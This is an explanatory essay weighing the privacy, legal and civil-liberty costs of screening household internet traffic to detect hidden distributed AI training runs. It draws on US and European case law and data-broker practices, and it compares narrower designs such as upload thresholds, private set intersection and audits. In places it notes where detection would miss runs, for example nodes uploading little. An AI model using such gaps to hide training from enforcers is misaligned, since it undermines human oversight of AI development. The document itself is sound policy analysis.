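In 2016, Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published the best-known measurement of what communications metadata (data about a communication, without its content) can disclose, using telephone records. They recruited 823 volunteers, whose phones supplied records of about 250,000 calls and 1.2 million text messages. Automated searches of public websites matched 32% of a sample of 30,000 numbers to a person or business. When the researchers searched by hand and used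 a cheap commercial database, they identified 82% of a sample of 250.

The researchers then tried to infer private facts about the volunteers. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology practice and calls from a pharmacy, and had phoned a hotline for a heart-monitoring device. The researchers concluded that this person had an irregular heartbeat, and confirmed this with other information.

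Home internet records would be less precise than phone records in some ways, because several people share a line and thousands of unrelated websites can share one Cloudflare address. But a household makes far more internet connections than phone calls, which gives an analyst more data. The phone study shows that leaving out the content does little to protect privacy, though it doesn't give an error rate for flow records.

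### American law on records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. But under the "third-party doctrine", people lose this protection for some information they give to companies. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in cheques and deposit slips held by the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it extended this reasoning to the numbers a person dials on a landline.

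The U.S. Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records from a phone company. On 29 June 2026, it extended this to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery had used a "geofence warrant" to make Google hand over data on phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this was a search even though it covered only two hours of movements. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

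The third-party doctrine survives. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), notes that the Court again contrasted location data with the "limited types of personal information" in *Miller* and *Smith*. Flow records could fall into either category. In *United States v. Forrester* (2008), a federal appeals court found that collecting the internet addresses a suspect had contacted and the total volume of data was not a search, likening both to dialled numbers. But the Court's two main reasons in *Chatrie* were that location data is very revealing and that people generate it just by using a phone. Both reasons apply quite well to a detailed history of a home's internet connections. The Fourth Amendment probably still doesn't protect a monthly volume total, but it may protect weeks of addresses and times.

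Searching the whole population for a traffic pattern would also raise a problem because, like a geofence warrant, it starts with a pattern and works back to a person. The civil liberties group EFF points to a 2024 appeals court ruling that the Fourth Amendment prohibits geofence warrants altogether. The *Chatrie* decision leaves open whether police can justify such a warrant by showing good grounds for every step.

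In 2018, a federal appeals court held that the city of Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when its smart meters recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because the city wanted to run its grid better, not prosecute anyone, but said its conclusion could change if police had easier access to the data. An enforcer using such data to look for training nodes would have a weaker argument than the city that its search was reasonable.

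Financial records have the least protection. In *United States v. Gratkowski* (2020), an appeals court found no reasonable expectation of privacy in either the Bitcoin blockchain or a customer's records at the exchange Coinbase. *Harper v. Werfel*, a later First Circuit case, describes a tax authority's demand for Coinbase's identity checks, transaction logs and correspondence with customers. The authority first sought records on all American customers over three years, but narrowed this to about 14,000 people after Coinbase resisted. One of them, James Harper, sued and lost. The ABA Banking Journal reports that the court saw no reasonable expectation of privacy in information he had voluntarily shared with Coinbase. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 30 June 2025, according to Law360's *James Harper, Petitioner v. Michael Faulkender*. *Chatrie* probably doesn't change this,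 since it distinguishes location data from bank records.

### Agencies that buy flow records

Some American agencies already buy flow records without a warrant. Senator Ron Wyden's office, in *Government Watchdogs Must Investigate Warrantless Purchases of Americans’ Internet Browsing Data* (2022), named the data broker Team Cymru as a supplier to the Navy's criminal investigators. Motherboard reported that internet providers give Team Cymru the records in return for information about security threats, almost certainly without their customers' knowledge.

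According to the privacy group EPIC's *DOD Agencies Provided Access to Petabytes of Data* (2022), the service draws on more than 550 collection points and adds at least 100 billion records a day. 404 Media's *U.S. Nuke Agency Buys Internet Backbone Data* reports a claim that the service covers over 90% of the world's internet traffic, and lists the Army, the FBI and the tax authority among the buyers. An enforcer might therefore be able to test a detector for training nodes without collecting new data, though the records may be too incomplete to show the rhythm of a training run's traffic.

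A 1986 federal law bars phone and internet companies from selling sensitive customer data to the government. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) explains that the law doesn't cover brokers, so companies can sell the data to a broker, which can sell it to the government. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* quotes a critic who compares this to police paying a landlord for a spare key instead of asking a judge for a warrant. The National Security Agency (NSA) defended its own purchases to Wyden, saying that the data has significant value for national security and cybersecurity and that it uses the data sparingly, according to Reuters' *US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows* (2024). *Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded, so it does not settle whether they may buy similar data.

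Congress has considered closing the gap several times. The House passed a ban in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In May 2026 a House committee added similar language to a funding bill, as Demand Progress reported in *House Committee Advances Privacy Protections Against Data Brokers* (2026). An enforcement scheme that relied on purchased records could lose access to them if such a ban became law.

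Nodes outside the United States come under different rules. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies make American providers hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. These could include messages and data from foreign participants in a run that used an American storage company. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law lapsed on 12 June 2026 but collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March. Congress is still arguing about renewal and whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications.

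### European law on watching everyone

European courts have ruled more directly on whether a government may monitor a whole population. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled a directive that required providers to store everyone's traffic data. In *La Quadrature du Net*, decided on 6 October 2020, it confirmed that governments may not order general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. They may order retention that targets particular people or places, and may tell a provider to preserve existing data once they suspect an offence.

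The Court made an exception for serious threats to national security that are genuine and either present or foreseeable. A government facing such a threat may order providers to retain everyone's data for a limited period, subject to review by a court or an independent body. Under similar conditions, it may have software analyse all users' traffic. The software's criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a person must check every match before the authorities act against anyone.

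A traffic detector for training nodes would need this exception. A government could argue that a secret attempt to build a dangerous AI is such a threat, but it would need evidence of a real danger and could not make the monitoring permanent. The reliability requirement would also be hard to meet, because nobody has yet measured such a detector's error rate on real traffic.

Identifying one suspect is easier. In a second *La Quadrature du Net* judgment, on 30 April 2024, the Court allowed a French agency to match internet addresses to the names of people suspected of sharing copyrighted files. Providers must keep the identity data strictly separate from other data, so that nobody can build a profile of a person's life. An enforcer who found an address in a public training run could probably use a similar procedure.

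The rules may soon change. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described national retention laws as fragmented and said the Commission was considering a new EU framework. In a companion briefing (2026), it reported that the Commission had planned to finish its impact assessment early in 2026 and might propose a law by the end of June. Police and prosecutors want consistent rules because the differences between national laws hamper investigations. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, opposes requiring providers to keep traffic data beyond what they need for service and billing, and calls such a requirement mass surveillance.

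The European Court of Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, takes a more permissive approach. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (25 May 2021), it held that intelligence agencies may intercept communications in bulk if there are safeguards from start to finish, including approval by an independent body at the outset, checks on necessity at each stage, and independent review afterwards. The British system failed because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants, and there were too few controls on the search terms. The Court also refused to assume that collecting metadata is less intrusive than collecting content. The case concerned foreign intelligence, though, so it offers only limited support for screening a country's own households.

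### How monitoring could harm people

An investigation can be expensive for a suspect even if it ends without a charge. In 2020 Google told Zachary McCoy, a Florida cyclist, that police wanted his data. He had ridden past a house three times on the day it was burgled, and a fitness app had recorded his location. His parents spent thousands of dollars from their savings on a lawyer before the police dropped him as a suspect. A nationwide traffic detector that wrongly flagged 100,000 lines could put many people in a similar position, and some would not know what their equipment had done to be flagged.

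Authorities also tend to use a successful tool more often. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*, Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Authorities have also used other data for purposes quite different from the original one. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports in *Sources aren’t safe when surveillance is for sale* that the government has used purchased data to track racial justice protesters and users of a Muslim prayer app. Traffic records gathered to find training nodes could also help identify a journalist's source or someone who shares films illegally.

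Some people would change their behaviour even if nobody investigated them. Jonathon Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia found that views of articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by about 20% after June 2013, when newspapers revealed the scale of NSA surveillance, even though reading those articles was legal. Similarly, a contributor to a small volunteer model might quit rather than explain a server to the police, even if the run was far below any legal limit. Hospitals might also avoid federated learning if its regular updates attracted inspectors. These losses are hard to measure because nobody sees the projects that people decide not to start.

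A repressive government could use software that finds groups of machines exchanging data at the same times to map a network of activists who share files. Exporting the detector as part of an international agreement would give such governments both the software and a respectable reason to use it. Central stores of traffic records would also attract foreign spies. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several US telecoms companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps.

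### Is the burden really "medium"?

Rahman rates the burden that traffic monitoring would place on uninvolved people as medium, between a chip registry (low) and bandwidth caps (extreme), but gives no reasons for the rating.

A burden rating of "medium" seems reasonable if burden means inconvenience, because most households would notice nothing, whereas a bandwidth cap would slow their internet every day. The rating seems too low if burden includes loss of privacy, because monitoring all 100 million lines would cover about 250 million people, whereas a registry would cover only owners of AI chips. The burden would also be very uneven, since most people would lose a little privacy while a much smaller number would be investigated.

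A medium rating for the privacy burden would be fair if providers only checked the monthly totals they already keep for billing, but the rating should be high if they sent detailed records of every line to a central database. A higher rating would strengthen Rahman's case against traffic monitoring.

### Can catastrophic risk justify wide surveillance?

The best-known argument that preventing a catastrophe can justify mass surveillance comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be thousands of them. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce a capability that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies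 become much better at preventing misuse and cooperating globally. In the worst cases, prevention might require constant surveillance of everyone. Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he accepts that such surveillance could itself enable a lasting tyranny.

If illegal training has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, and monitoring cuts that risk by a tenth, then monitoring would save an expected 800,000 lives. Many people would accept some loss of privacy to save that many.

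Critics can apply the same calculation to the risk of tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last indefinitely and would itself be a catastrophe. If monitoring made that outcome even slightly more likely, the harm could cancel the benefit. Nobody can estimate either probability well, so the calculation is mainly a reason to take both dangers seriously.

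Buterin worries about both AI catastrophe and surveillance. In *Why I support privacy* (2025), he argues that whoever has the information has the power, and that access created for trustworthy officials can pass to hackers or a worse government. His proposed soft pause reflects this concern, because it would restrict industrial chips without requiring anyone to watch what people do online. He generally favours technologies that help people defend themselves over giving a central authority more control.

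Experts also disagree about whether bulk monitoring works. In 2014 a US oversight board reviewed the NSA's collection of Americans' phone records. It found no case involving a threat to the country in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. But David Anderson, then Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, examined bulk interception in 2016 and concluded that it had proved useful. The two programmes were different, and neither finding applies directly to detecting AI training.

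For distributed training, the argument depends heavily on how many people could build a dangerous model. Bostrom's case for watching individuals applies when almost anyone could cause a catastrophe. If only a dozen companies and a few governments can build such a model, agreements and inspections aimed at them would address most of the risk. A training run also takes weeks or months, so an enforcer has more time than police would have to stop someone with a homemade bomb. The case for screening households is weak at present because the benefit depends on a detector that nobody has shown to work and that would have to find runs other measures had missed. The case would become much stronger if better methods let small groups train dangerous models on a few servers.

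### Narrower designs and what they miss

An enforcer could avoid much of the privacy harm by starting with public sources. Announcements, dashboards and on-chain records would have been enough to notice Covenant-72B and estimate its size. However, a concealed operation would go undetected until a whistleblower or a sales record exposed it.

**Court orders** would then restrict the enforcer to the private records of named suspects or accounts. For example, a judge could order Cloudflare to identify the owners of the storage accounts used in a run, without exposing its millions of other customers. This restriction would barely hinder the enforcer once it has a lead, but the enforcer can't use court orders to find the first node of a hidden run. Each order also takes time, especially if the records are in another country.

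If a government still wanted to screen all lines, it could require providers to apply a volume threshold themselves and report only the lines above it. If one household in 1,000 uploaded more than 1 TB a month, providers would report 100,000 lines at that threshold and keep the other 99.9 million private. The threshold would miss any design in which nodes upload little. A 2 TB threshold would protect more people's privacy but might also miss nodes like Covenant-72B's, which may have uploaded an average of only 1 to 2 TB a month, including breaks.

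Keeping traffic records only briefly would reduce what an official could misuse or a hacker could steal. A week of detailed records should be enough to test whether two lines share a training schedule. Deleting everything after two weeks would leave a thirteenth of what a six-month archive holds. But an inspector who discovered a run in its fifth month could no longer reconstruct the first four months from traffic, and might be unable to prove that the run had exceeded a FLOP limit. Ordering providers to preserve the records of lines under suspicion would solve part of this problem.

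The enforcer could also use queries that reveal only matches. Suppose it has a list of addresses where people have installed AI chips, and a provider has a list of addresses with suspicious traffic. A technique called private set intersection lets them find the addresses on both lists without showing each other the rest. Both sides first convert each address x into a number h(x) by the same method. The provider raises its numbers to a secret power a, and the enforcer raises its own to a secret power b. They exchange the results and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. Since

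(h(x)^a)^b = (h(x)^b)^a

an address on both lists gives the same final number, while the others look random. The arithmetic takes place in a number system where working out the secret powers is impractical.

In the earlier example, a detector flagged 950 nodes and about 100,000 innocent lines. If 60% of the nodes and 3% of the innocent lines have a record of a chip purchase, the enforcer would see 570 nodes and 3,000 innocent addresses. It would not learn about the other 97,000 or so innocent customers, but it would miss 380 nodes that the detector had found. It would also miss matches where the two lists write an address differently, and it could not study the unmatched lines to improve the detector. Someone would still have to check the enforcer's list, because an official could add a political opponent's address to it.

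**Independent audit** gives up the least detection, since its drawbacks are mainly expense and some delay. Auditors could record who searches the data and why, and place test nodes on ordinary lines to measure how often the detector finds them. They could also publish how many flagged people turned out to be innocent, and the government could commit in advance to ending the programme if that number was too high. However, audits usually find abuse only after it has happened. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed that the FBI had improperly searched Section 702 data about 278,000 times over several years, including for information on protesters and donors to a political campaign, even though it had rules against such searches at the time.
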